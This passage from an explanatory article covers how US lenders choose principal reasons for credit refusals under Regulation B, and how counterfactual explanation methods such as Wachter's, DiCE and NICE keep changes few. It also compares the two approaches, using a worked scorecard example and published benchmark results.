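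A lender that listed time in job on its notice for this reason would have trouble with Regulation B, because the commentary limits the reasons to factors the system scored. The first version fits this rule better because it assigns −20 to income and 0 to time in job. On an additive scorecard, its SHAP values also equal the gaps from the average. The second version's values can differ from those gaps if features correlate, even on such a scorecard.

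### Grouping inputs under one reason

When a lender groups several inputs under one reason, as Sudjianto and Burakov do with the inputs about a credit card, its choice of groups can decide which reasons appear. In the comparison with all applicants, card balances had the largest gap, at 25 points. If the lender had instead scored three separate inputs, the gaps might have been 10 points for the total balance, 9 for the number of cards near their limit and 6 for the share of credit in use. The four largest gaps would then have been payment history (20), length of credit history (15), total balance (10) and cards near their limit (9). Card debt would have fallen from first place to third and fourth, and time in job, with its gap of 8, would have dropped off the list.

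Grouping avoids this and stops near-duplicates from taking up several of the four places. But it can hide something that hurt the applicant. If a recent missed payment lowers the score by 15 points and a long clean record before it raises it by 12, a group called "payment history" has a net effect of only −3 and may not be listed as a reason. The lender could count only the negative inputs in each group, but this would make groups with many inputs look worse than groups with few.

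When inputs interact, a group's SHAP value can depend on whether the lender groups the inputs before or after calculating SHAP values. Suppose three inputs together lower an applicant's score by 30 points, but any one or two of them alone have no effect. SHAP assigns −10 to each input, so two of them add up to −20. If the lender combines those two into one feature before running SHAP, SHAP splits the 30 points between two features, and the combined one gets −15.

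When a lender groups features, the reasons it gives must still be specific. "Card balances" identifies a particular part of the applicant's credit report, while "credit history" could cover almost everything in it, including the balances. Broader groups let a lender cover more of the model in four reasons, but make each reason less helpful to the applicant. The sample forms don't define how broad a group can be, because they are optional lists of common reasons. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook, a lender whose actual reasons are missing from a form should add them or substitute them for the listed ones.

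### Tests of the tools that generate reasons

Lenders can explain credit models with commercial software or open-source tools such as SHAP. In *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests new technology in finance, describes a study of these tools that it ran with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of the Stanford Graduate School of Business. They applied tools from seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and several open-source tools to a range of underwriting models.

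A related paper, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, lists fidelity, consistency and usability as the properties the study examined. Fidelity broadly means that the explanation reflects what the model does. On the scorecard, for example, a lender could check a two-item list by setting the applicant's points for card balances and payment history to the average for all applicants. This would raise the score by 45 points, while doing the same with the other four features would raise it by only 15, so the list contains the features that account for most of the gap.

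Consistency between tools matters because the reasons an applicant receives should not depend on which tool the lender bought. But two tools can disagree without either being faulty if they use different reference groups. Tools that agree can also be inaccurate, since two that use the same reference group and treat correlated features the same way may make the same mistakes.

In announcing the study's results, FinRegLab (2022) reported that some of the tools can help lenders deal with the transparency problems of machine-learned models. It added that lenders should interpret the tools' output carefully because many of the models' features are correlated.

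Usability in the study concerned lenders and their legal obligations, so a tool could do well on all three properties and still produce notices that applicants misunderstand. At an online event held by the CFPB in October 2020, teams from the financial industry proposed improvements to the notices themselves, including chatbots, personalised videos and more information on what applicants could do to get approved next time. Consumer Compliance Outlook reports no test of whether these proposals helped anyone.

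### Does the duty apply to complex models?

Some lenders use models so complex that they cannot easily tell which features caused a refusal. The CFPB at first emphasised the flexibility of the rules, noting in a blog post on notices for AI models that lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted, or how it relates to creditworthiness. This makes it easier to comply, but an applicant given an unfamiliar reason with no explanation may learn little from it.

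The CFPB's later guidance was stricter. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it concluded that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. A second circular, 2023-03, covered the proper use of the sample forms.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, among 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day (*Withdrawn Guidance*). In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency gave general reasons and did not single out either circular for criticism. It said that it now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on firms, that it is cutting back its enforcement, and that it does not consider firms' reliance on the old guidance a reason to keep it. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" while it reviews the documents.

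The withdrawal removed the CFPB's interpretation but left the duty in place. Regulation B still requires specific principal reasons, the commentary still requires them to be the actual reasons for the decision, and neither contains an exception for complex models. A lender that cannot identify its reasons has no obvious way to comply. The risk of getting caught has changed, however. The CFPB wrote that it would limit its enforcement to what the statutes require, and that much of its enforcement overlaps with that of other federal and state authorities.

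### Changes in 2026

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July, but did not change the section on notices. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center, a critic of the amendments, lists adverse action notices among the unchanged parts.

The amendments may still make the notices less useful for challenging discrimination. Under the old regulation, an applicant could challenge a practice for its disparate impact, meaning that it looked neutral but disadvantaged a protected group, unless the lender had a good enough business reason for it. The CFPB now takes the position that ECOA does not allow disparate impact claims. The only exception is for neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies as stand-ins for protected characteristics, intending to favour or disadvantage people.

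If recent immigrants tend to have lived at their address for less time, a notice that gives "length of residence" as a reason might once have been the first piece of evidence in a disparate impact claim under Regulation B. Under the new rule, the applicant would need evidence of the lender's intentions, which a list of features is unlikely to contain. The NCLC says disparate impact claims remain possible for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and under some state laws. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have the new rule vacated.

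In November 2026, the Federal Reserve, which supervises many banks, warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). PYMNTS adds that an applicant's rights after a refusal depend on how the lender got the rental record. If it came in a consumer report, the lender must identify the company that supplied it. If the applicant provided it directly, the lender has no such company to name, but the notice must still list a missed rent payment if it was a principal reason for the refusal.

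## How do counterfactual methods keep the number of changes small?

A counterfactual explanation can change many features at once. A lender could tell the applicant from the six-feature scorecard how to gain a few points on every feature, and the model would approve someone who made those changes. Researchers therefore build a preference for few changes into the search. Some measure the distance between the applicant and the altered version in a way that favors few changes, and others count the changes directly or make them one at a time.

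### A penalty plus a distance

The best-known method borrows its mathematics from training, in which a computer adjusts a model's weights to fit past cases. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the person's features instead, looking for the values x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this formula, x stands for the person's actual features, x′ for the altered features, f(x′) for the model's score on the altered features, and y′ for the target score. The squared term penalizes missing the target, d(x, x′) is the distance between the actual and altered features, and λ (lambda) sets how much a miss counts relative to distance. The computer raises λ until the score is close enough to the target.

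On the scorecard, the applicant has 160 points and the target is 200. Suppose that d is the sum of the squared changes in points. The best compromise then adds only 15 points in total when λ is 0.1, about 34 when λ is 1, and about 39 when λ is 10. The total approaches 40 without reaching it, and an applicant with 199 points is still refused, so a lender would have to set the target slightly above its real pass mark. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a model of diabetes risk with a target of 0.5, and the counterfactuals they print also miss it slightly, with scores of 0.51.

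### Three measures of change

The distance d determines how many features change. L0 distance is the number of features changed, L1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes, and L2 is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The table compares three ways for the applicant to gain the missing 40 points.

| Way of gaining 40 points | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
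| 40 on card balances | 1 | 40 | 40.0 |
| 20 on payment history, 20 on card balances | 2 | 40 | 28.3 |
| 6.7 on each of the six features | 6 | 40 | 16.3 |

L2 is lower for the even spread because each further point on the same feature adds more to the sum of squares. The first point added to card balances increases the sum by 1 and the tenth increases it by 19, so a point on an untouched feature always adds less than a further point on one already changed. Wachter and colleagues observe the same tendency in research on adversarial perturbations, small alterations that make a classifier give a different answer. Most of those methods change many variables slightly, so an altered photograph can look the same to a person.

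Under L1, the tenth point on a feature adds as much distance as the first. Unweighted L1 therefore gives all three rows the same distance of 40, whether the change is spread across features or concentrated in one. When some features yield more points per unit of distance than others, the total distance is smallest if as many points as possible come from the feature with the highest yield, and another feature changes only when that one runs out.

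### Scaling by the median absolute deviation

Raw features come in different units, so a distance that adds them up needs a common scale. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

The MAD of a feature is the median distance between people's values and the feature's median. For five people with incomes of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 200 thousand, the median is 30, the distances from it are 10, 5, 0, 5 and 170, and the MAD is 5. The standard deviation is about 69, almost entirely because of the income of 200 thousand.

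The next table gives invented MADs for the scorecard, measured in points, and the distance that each ten-point gain would add.

| Feature | MAD | Points still available | Distance per ten points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment history | 10 | 40 | 1.00 |
| Card balances | 15 | 45 | 0.67 |
| Length of credit history | 8 | 30 | 1.25 |
| Income | 8 | 15 | 1.25 |
| Time in job | 8 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Recent applications | 5 | 10 | 2.00 |

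Card balances have the lowest rate and enough points available, so scaled L1 changes only them, from 30 to 70, at a distance of 2.67. With the same MADs, L2 would still change six features, adding 16.6 points to card balances, 7.4 to payment history, 4.7 each to length of credit history, income and time in job, and 1.8 to recent applications.

L1 tends to produce few changes, but it does not guarantee the fewest. If length of credit history had a MAD of 20, each ten points there would add only 0.5 to the distance. The solution with the smallest total distance, 2.17, would use all 30 points available on that feature and take the other 10 from card balances. It would change two features when changing one would have been enough.

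The MAD also fails for some common features. If more than half of the applicants have no missed payments, the median is zero and most differences from it are zero, so the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. A lender would need another scale for such features.

### The law-school example

Wachter and colleagues tested the distances on their network for predicting law students' first-year grades. For five students, they asked what would have to change for the prediction to equal the average. The table shows three of these students, with undergraduate grade average first and entrance test score second.

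| Student | Actual values | Unscaled L2 | Scaled L2 | Scaled L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 2 | 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 5 | 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

The first two students had above-average predictions, so their counterfactuals lower their results. Unscaled L2 produces impossible grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4 because it treats one grade point and one test point as equally large changes, even though grades cover a much smaller range than test scores. L2 scaled by the standard deviation gives believable values but still changes both grades and test scores. L1 scaled by the MAD leaves all five students' grades unchanged.

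Race was the network's third feature. For the two Black students among the five, the counterfactuals also changed race to white, which shows that the network's predictions for them depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that race may still have affected a result when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because a counterfactual describes only some of the features on which the result depends.

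The law-school model has only three features, too few to show much about sparsity. Its table also rounds grades to one decimal place, so a change of 0.04 could appear as no change, which matters for some of the later results. The diabetes model has eight features, and the three counterfactuals printed for it change one, one and two of them.

### Does spread measure effort?

Suppose a second lender uses the same scorecard, but payment records vary more among its applicants, so payment history has a MAD of 16 instead of 10. Raising payment history from 20 to its maximum of 60 now gives a distance of 2.5, which is less than the 2.67 for card balances. This lender would tell the same applicant to improve their payment history and would not mention card balances. The applicant might be able to pay down a card within months, whereas missed payments can count against them for years.

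Barocas and colleagues point out that scaling features by their spread in one lender's data might make $5,000 of extra income equivalent to one more year in the job, while a competitor's data might make $10,000 equivalent to that year. The spread of a feature shows how much applicants differ from each other, but an applicant needs to know how hard the feature is to change. Age, for example, varies widely among borrowers, so dividing a change in age by age's median absolute deviation (MAD) makes a large change look small.

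Wachter and colleagues offer the scaled L1 distance only as a sensible first choice, to refine for the task and the person. They also want it to help people check their records for mistakes. For that purpose, L1 corresponds to an assumption that errors in different features are independent and occasionally large. Effort is irrelevant here, since a large error in an income figure is no harder to correct than a small one. But the spread among applicants is a doubtful scale for errors too, because incomes can vary enormously and still be accurate in the lender's files.

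When an explanation is meant as advice, Barocas and colleagues suggest measuring distance by the money, effort or time a change would take. If each point on card balances took the applicant a week and each point on payment history took a month, the method would choose card balances, however widely the two features vary in the lender's data. Several researchers have built such measures into their methods, either by assuming the values or by asking users. Barocas and colleagues doubt that this fully solves the problem, because the difficulty of a change differs from person to person and people may be unable to state every constraint on their lives. If a lender guesses one set of values for everybody, its scale is more relevant than an arbitrary one, but it may still advise an applicant with no spare cash to pay off a card.

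A single action can also change several features at once. Barocas and colleagues point out that someone who waits for a raise gains both income and time in the job. On the scorecard, a year of regular payments with no new applications might add 15 points for payment history, 10 for length of credit history, 10 for time in job and 5 for recent applications, which together make up the 40 required. An L0 distance would count this as four changes and rank it behind paying down a card, even though the applicant would see it as one plan, and possibly the easiest one available.

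A lender can avoid choosing a single scale by offering several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend. The letter would be longer, but this applicant could learn about both card balances and payment history and choose between them.

### Counting the changes directly

To change as few features as possible, a computer can minimise L0 directly. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, call a counterfactual optimal if no other counterfactual for that person changes fewer features. On the scorecard, the minimum is one change, to either card balances or payment history. Both options have the same L0, so minimising it doesn't determine which to select. L0 also doesn't measure the size of a change, and Brughmans and colleagues object that a raise of $200 counts the same as a raise of $10,000.

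2019 work by Berk Ustun and others, and separate work by Chris Russell the same year, uses mixed integer programming, a technique for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. The simplest version gives each feature a switch that is either 0 or 1, and a feature may change only if its switch is 1. The solver looks for a way to raise the score to 200 with the fewest switches set to 1. The lender can lock the switch for age at 0, or give each feature a weight and minimise the total weight of the changed features instead. Blanc and colleagues note that these methods work only for linear models.

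For other models, the obvious approach is to try changing each feature alone, then every pair, then every group of three. With 250 features, there are 31,125 pairs, about 2.6 million groups of three and about 159 million groups of four. Blanc and colleagues found a much faster search for monotone models, in which raising a given feature can only push the decision in one direction. The work this search requires depends mainly on the model's sensitivity, which is the largest number of features that could each flip one person's decision on their own, and only slightly on the total number of features. They also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in general.

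### Making or undoing changes one at a time

Most practical methods find a small number of changes without proving that it is the smallest. David Martens and Foster Provost published an early method for document classifiers in 2014. Wachter and colleagues describe its use on web pages that a classifier had labelled as adult content. The method deletes words from the page and gives the deleted words as the explanation. It stops deleting as soon as the label changes, which keeps the list short.

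Later versions replace a feature's value with its average or most common value, since a loan application has no words to delete. On the scorecard, the search would replace card balances first and payment history second. Those two replacements add 45 points, so the search would stop with two features.

DiCE, which Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan introduced in 2020, generates a varied set of counterfactuals and then trims them, moving changed numbers back towards the person's own values as long as the decision stays favourable. Suppose its search had added 25 points to payment history, 20 to card balances, 10 to length of credit history and 5 to time in job. The total of 60 is more than the applicant needs, so trimming could undo the two smallest changes, leaving 45 points from two features. It could not reduce the changes to one feature, because neither remaining change is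 enough alone and trimming never makes a change larger.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a stricter form of trimming. The procedure starts with every feature free to take any value, then tries fixing each one in turn at the person's actual value. A feature stays fixed if changes to the remaining free features could still change the decision. The features left free are "subset-minimal", meaning that no smaller selection from them could change the decision.

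Even this may not be the shortest list, because the result depends on the order in which the procedure checks the features. If it goes down the scorecard in table order, it holds payment history, card balances and length of credit history fixed, because the other three features still offer 45 points between them. It cannot hold income, time in job or recent applications fixed as well, so all three end up on the list. In the reverse order, the list contains only payment history.

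NICE, an algorithm by Brughmans and colleagues, finds the most similar person in the training data whom the model correctly placed in the other class, then copies that person's values into the applicant's record one at a time. The version designed for sparsity always copies the value that moves the score furthest. Suppose the nearest approved borrower has 45 points for payment history, 50 for card balances and 15 for length of credit history, and matches the applicant on everything else. Copying payment history brings the applicant to 185 points, and copying card balances brings them to 205. The model now approves the applicant, so NICE stops and leaves length of credit history unchanged. NICE always finds an answer, because copying every value would reproduce a case that the model approves. An earlier case-based method by Mark Keane and Barry Smyth allows at most two changes, but sometimes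 finds no counterfactual within that limit.

### How many features do these methods change?

Ignatiev and colleagues ran several methods on the same 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, each with 7 to 60 features. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, ran some of the same methods on a 23-feature credit dataset from the scoring company FICO. The table gives the average number of features each method changed. Growing Spheres, a 2017 method, searches in widening rings around the person's data point.

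| Method | Tree ensembles (Ignatiev and colleagues) | Neural networks (Ignatiev and colleagues) | Logistic regression on FICO data (Sun and colleagues) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wachter | 20.6 | 20.1 | 23 |
| Growing Spheres | 3.5 | 9.8 | 23 |
| DiCE | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Subset-minimal search | 2.0 | 2.1 | not tested |

Counterfactuals that change two or three features are routine in 2026, even for complex models. The subset-minimal search changed only one feature in at least half of the cases for both types of model. It did not minimise the size of the changes, so some of those single changes may be large.

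Wachter and colleagues chose L1 to keep changes few, but the results for their method seem to contradict that aim. The optimiser, the procedure that searches for the minimum, may explain why. Minimising L1 exactly tends to give few changes, but an optimiser usually stops before it reaches the exact minimum. Their optimiser, ADAM, moves every number by about the same small amount in its first step. If that step crosses the cutoff, the search can end with every feature slightly different. The figures from Sun and colleagues fit this account, because the largest change to any numerical feature averaged only 0.01 on their scale. Under L0, such a change counts in full, although a lender that rounded its figures would never print it. An implementation may also use a different distance measure from the original method's, which would change the count.

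Growing Spheres changed 3.5 features in one test and all 23 in the other, so a method's name doesn't reliably indicate how many features it will change. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, attribute many such differences to inconsistent data preparation, models and definitions. When they compared 14 methods on 18 datasets under common conditions, DiCE was again one of the two that changed the fewest features. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) adds that papers introducing a method generally show it outperforming others on selected measures, and that very similar methods can produce quite different counterfactuals for the same person.

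A low number of changes can also be a sign of failure, so the number means little without the method's success rate. In *FCx*, Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) tested a method called CEM on US census data. It changed an average of 0.55 features, so some people's records did not change at all, and it produced the desired result in only 55 percent of cases.

### Few changes or a plausible combination?

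A counterfactual that changes only one feature can describe a person who is unlikely to exist. Sun and colleagues give the example of a 21-year-old with three years of credit history who learns that 15 years would have been enough. That may be true of the model, but a 21-year-old with 15 years of credit history would have started borrowing at age six.

The conflict arises because features rise and fall together. Suppose a model adds up two features, both measured in standard deviations, and an applicant who is average on both needs two more points. They could gain two points on one feature or one point on each. If the features follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, the combination produced by two small changes is about 22,000 times as common as the one produced by a single large change. With no correlation, it is less than three times as common. A method that minimises the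 number of changes will choose the rarer combination in both cases.

Plausibility matters partly because a model has seen few examples of rare combinations of features, so its predictions for them are less reliable. Two models trained on the same data are also more likely to agree about common cases than about rare ones. Brughmans and colleagues describe an applicant who gets the $8,000 raise that the bank recommended, but a new model refuses the loan again. Rare combinations can still be possible, however. Someone who inherits money and pays off every card may look unusual beside other borrowers with the same payment history, but the advice to reduce their balances would still have been good.

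Tests generally confirm the conflict between plausibility and sparsity. Brughmans and colleagues generated 160,000 counterfactuals across 40 datasets and found that more plausible ones tended to change more features or move further from the person. In the comparison by Furman and colleagues, the methods that changed the fewest features did not produce the most plausible results. *PAR* (2026) introduces a method designed for plausibility and reports that the method mainly sacrifices closeness to the person and sparsity.

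It is harder to judge how much realism counterfactuals lose by changing only a few features. On the FICO data, DiCE's counterfactuals were much less likely under Sun and colleagues' statistical model of the data than counterfactuals that changed all 23 features. But the changes to all 23 features were so small that the result barely differed from a real applicant, so it was bound to look realistic. Counterfactuals that change few features can also be realistic. On the German Credit data, Sun and colleagues' own method, which moves the person towards a typical case with the other outcome, changed 1.2 features on average and produced combinations almost as likely as those from the best rival method. On the FICO data, it did little better than DiCE.

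Markou and colleagues tested plausibility with explicit rules. On a census dataset with nine features, a counterfactual failed if it made the person younger or, in a stricter version, if it added education without adding years of age. CEM changed 2.1 features on average, and about 22 percent of its counterfactuals passed. Their own method, FCx, changed about 4.6, and between 75 and 83 percent passed. The comparison favours FCx, because they trained it on the rules they used for scoring. But it also shows why some sparse counterfactuals are useless to the person, since a method with no rule about age can recommend becoming younger.

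Sun and colleagues propose a compromise for methods that copy values from a typical approved case. If the first combination that changes the decision is too rare, the method keeps copying values until it reaches a common one. Each extra value makes the explanation longer, and Sun and colleagues admit that deciding when to stop is hard. For the 21-year-old, the next value copied might be the typical borrower's age, which would make the combination believable, but the applicant could not act on it.

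## Do principal reasons and counterfactuals name the same features?

Principal reasons and counterfactuals can name entirely different features. Suppose the lender with the six-feature scorecard finds two principal reasons by comparing the applicant with people just above the pass mark. The letter lists payment history and length of credit history. The counterfactual with the smallest scaled distance changes only card balances, from 30 points to 70. The table shows what each method uses.

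| Feature | Points below applicants just above the pass mark | Points still available | Scaled distance of gaining 40 points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment history | 30 | 40 | 4.00 |
| Card balances | 10 | 45 | 2.67 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 | not possible |
| Time in job | 5 | 20 | not possible |
| Income | −5 | 15 | not possible |
| Recent applications | −15 | 10 | not possible |

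The lender picks the applicant's largest deficiencies as principal reasons, whether or not fixing them would be enough to pass. Length of credit history is the second reason, even though full points for it would bring the applicant only to 190, which is below the pass mark. The counterfactual search looks for the easiest way to reach the pass mark and doesn't compare the applicant with other people. The change it finds would give the applicant 70 points for card balances, although people who just passed average 40.

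Much of the disagreement disappears if the counterfactual may only use values from the same reference point as the principal reasons. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features that reverses the decision when all of them take their reference values, where no smaller subset does. If the reference values are the averages of people just above the pass mark, the applicant has exactly two such explanations: payment history with length of credit history, and payment history with card balances. The lender's two principal reasons are therefore also a counterfactual explanation.

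This holds for additive scorecards in general. If a lender adds up the shortfalls, largest first, and stops on reaching the missing points, no smaller set of features could reverse the decision by changing to their reference values. The two letters in the example differ because the distance search could raise card balances well past the average.

### Justification and recourse

Barocas and colleagues attribute the difference to the explanations' purposes. They connect principal reasons with procedural justice, the idea that a person deserves to know which factors dominated a decision. These reasons tend to be serious deficiencies, including ones that seem to rule the applicant out. Counterfactuals are meant to show people how their choices affect the result, so they favour small shortfalls that an applicant could fix before applying again.

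An applicant who gets only the counterfactual might never learn about other features that were "crucial marks against her". Under the scorecard, an applicant could pay down their credit cards and get the loan without learning that their payment record is much worse than that of people who barely passed. That would matter if the next lender gave payment history more weight, or if the record contained a mistake.

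Barocas and colleagues add that people rarely discuss the choice between the two methods, or even recognise it as a choice. US law does not settle it. The Senate hoped that applicants would learn where their credit status is deficient, which seems to favour counterfactuals, as some scholars have said. But the official methods for choosing reasons do not use the pass mark as counterfactuals do.

### Features that nobody can change

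The choice matters most when a decision depends on something the person cannot change. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. The bank would have approved the applicant if they were five to ten years younger, or if they had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 more a year. Age influenced the decision most, but a search limited to changeable features returns only debt and income. The applicant sees a financial problem to work on and has no reason to ask whether the bank should use age this way.

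Age is missing from the counterfactual in this example because the search was restricted to features the person can change, not because of the counterfactual format. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh stipulate that age was also the nearest route to approval, so an unrestricted search would have found it. Researchers restrict the search because nobody can follow advice to become younger. Wachter and colleagues note the opposite problem, that a single counterfactual may contain only facts the person cannot change, even when they could have succeeded by changing something else. This is one reason they recommend offering several.

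Principal reasons do not guarantee disclosure either. If most people just above the pass mark were also close to retirement, the applicant's gap on age would be small, and age might not be listed.

Even an unrestricted counterfactual is poor evidence that a feature did not matter. Wachter and colleagues warn that in the law-school example, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. The same applies to lending. Suppose a lender's model subtracted 10 points from the score of every member of some group. If a member was 40 points short, changing group would not be enough, so a search for one change would choose card balances, even though group membership had also lowered the score. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

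### Can an important feature make no difference?

Lenders with complex models often choose their reasons by SHAP value. Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed a case in which the feature with the highest SHAP value never affects the decision. In loan terms, an applicant has three warning signs, A, B and C, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the lender refuses anyone who scores 1 or more on this formula:

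A + B + 10AC + 10BC

An applicant with all three signs scores 22. Relative to an applicant with none, the SHAP values are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. But removing only C leaves a score of 2, and the lender still refuses. C adds nothing to the score unless A or B is present. Reversing the decision requires removing both A and B.

Applying SHAP to the decision itself, with a refusal counted as 1 and an approval as 0, still doesn't show which changes would reverse the decision. C then gets zero, and A and B get 0.5 each. But a lender that refused only people with both A and B would produce the same three values, and removing either sign would then be enough for approval. In a third example, a feature with a SHAP value of zero can reverse the decision by itself, because its effects cancel out when averaged over the different orders in which features are added.

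The first of these problems arises only when features interact. On an additive scorecard, if any set of features reverses the decision, at least one such set includes the feature with the largest shortfall. But even in a simple model, applicants with similar SHAP values may need different changes to be approved. Fernández-Loría and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with 12 features to loans from Lending Club, an online lending platform, and simulated a lender that refused anyone whose estimated risk of default was above 23 percent. Two refused applicants had the same top features by SHAP value, but one had six counterfactual explanations and the other had 15. The only explanation they shared was that the loan was too large.

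The reference point made a large difference here too. The first applicant had asked for $16,122 more than the average loan, but only $123 more than the amount expected for approved applicants with similar characteristics. With the second reference point, loan size disappeared from the explanations, leaving only an income $32,568 lower than expected.

### How often do the lists differ in practice?

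*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) compared two counterfactual methods, DiCE and Wachter's, with SHAP and LIME. LIME scores features by fitting a simple model to predictions near the person's case. On two of the paper's three datasets, one on income and one on credit, changing features outside the top three generated more counterfactuals than changing any of the top three.

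The differences were larger in a model that used over 200 features to predict whether a patient would be admitted to hospital. DiCE ranked triage measurements first, LIME ranked the patient's main complaint first, and SHAP ranked demographic features first. The two counterfactual methods also disagreed with each other, as did LIME and SHAP, so the difference between importance scores and counterfactuals explains only part of the variation.

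In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024) tested whether a list of four reasons contains any feature that could reverse the refusal on its own, a question closer to an applicant's concerns. With a logistic regression on FICO's home equity data, 77.3 percent of the SHAP lists and 92.7 percent of the LIME lists contained no such feature. They call these "reasons without recourse".

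Part of that failure was unavoidable. Of the people refused, 36.8 percent would have had to change at least two features to reverse the decision, and 22.2 percent could not have reversed it at all. Only 41 percent could have reversed it by changing a single feature, and SHAP listed such a feature for just over half of them. The result was worse on the German Credit data, where about 74 percent of refused applicants had such a feature but none of the SHAP lists included one. Only nine of that dataset's 36 features could change, which makes it an especially hard test for a method that ignores whether people can change a feature. Excluding the unchangeable features helped, but 65 percent of the lists still contained no feature that would have worked alone.

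These figures do not show that the SHAP lists explained the score incorrectly. They also leave out combinations of features, and changing two listed features together might have reversed a decision.

### When do they agree?

Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, proved that the two approaches can give identical scores. They started from a simple way of turning counterfactuals into importance scores, which is to count how often each feature changes across a set of them. The proof requires three adjustments:

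- Each counterfactual has one point to share equally among the features it changes.
- SHAP uses the counterfactuals as its reference group and explains the decision instead of the score.
- Every change is necessary, meaning that undoing any of the changes, alone or together, brings back the original decision.

On the scorecard, raising payment history to 50 points and length of credit history to 30 meets the last condition. The total is 210, and undoing either change takes the applicant back below 200. Both methods then give each feature a half. These equal shares hide a difference that SHAP would show if applied to the score, where one feature would get 30 points and the other 20.

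Without the last condition, counting can be misleading. In an example from Albini and colleagues, a counterfactual changes five features, one of which has no effect on the decision. Counting gives each feature a fifth of the importance, while SHAP gives them 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0.

Albini and colleagues also measured how much each adjustment changed the ranking of features on three datasets, two of them about credit. They used a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Removing unnecessary changes from the counterfactuals altered the rankings a lot, with correlations between old and new rankings of 0.03 to 0.77 for the counting method and 0.43 to 0.84 for SHAP. After that, switching SHAP from the score to the decision barely altered the rankings (0.94 to 0.97). The theorem gives little reason to expect ordinary adverse action notices to name the same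 features as counterfactuals, because a lender that follows the official methods compares points with an average and does not look for necessary changes.

Later papers also combine the two approaches. *FLEX* (2025) derives importance scores from counterfactuals for one person, for a group of similar people and for a whole dataset. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) starts with a counterfactual and divides the improvement among the features that changed. *GradCFA* (2026) reports that SHAP and a score based on counterfactuals ranked the same feature first in three models, including one for credit approval. The rankings differed more lower down, where the scores were very small, but those lower ranks matter when a notice lists four reasons.

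Logic-based research answers this more exactly, with sets of features instead of scores. Ignatiev and colleagues describe sets of features that guarantee a decision whatever values the other features have, and sets whose values could be changed to alter it. If no set contains superfluous features, every set of one kind shares at least one feature with every set of the other.

On the scorecard, changing either payment history or card balances alone could reverse the refusal, so any set of features that guarantees the refusal must include both. It also needs at least two more, such as length of credit history and time in job, because the remaining two could then add only 25 points. A complete justification in this strict sense therefore takes four features, although changing one can be enough for approval.

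A feature therefore belongs to some set of one kind exactly when it belongs to some set of the other, as *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) notes. If an applicant received every possible list, both kinds would name the same features overall. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the Shapley values that SHAP estimates can rank a feature that appears in none of these sets above one that does.

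### Which purpose should come first?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano argued in 2020 that recourse has special moral value because people make long-term plans and need to know which actions will work. Someone with recourse can reverse a harmful decision and can expect to do so in a range of other circumstances. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call the resulting position "recourse-first" and instead defend an "understanding-first" position, which holds that an explanation should above all convey the core reasons for the decision.

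Their main objection to recourse-first is that advice shifts responsibility to the person who receives it. They imagine a fire that spread quickly because a landlord had used flammable materials, against safety regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountains. The tenants could have done these things, but the explanation conceals that the landlord was at fault. Similarly, a bank that refuses an applicant and offers advice about debt may draw attention away from a questionable model.

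Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also worry about "explanation hacking". A complex model can have thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, so a firm can search for one that suits it, much as a researcher can try different analyses until one gives a significant result. They want developers to register their assumptions in advance and keep to them. Registration would also be useful for principal reasons, because a US lender can choose between the two official averages and so decide whether card balances appear among the applicant's two reasons.

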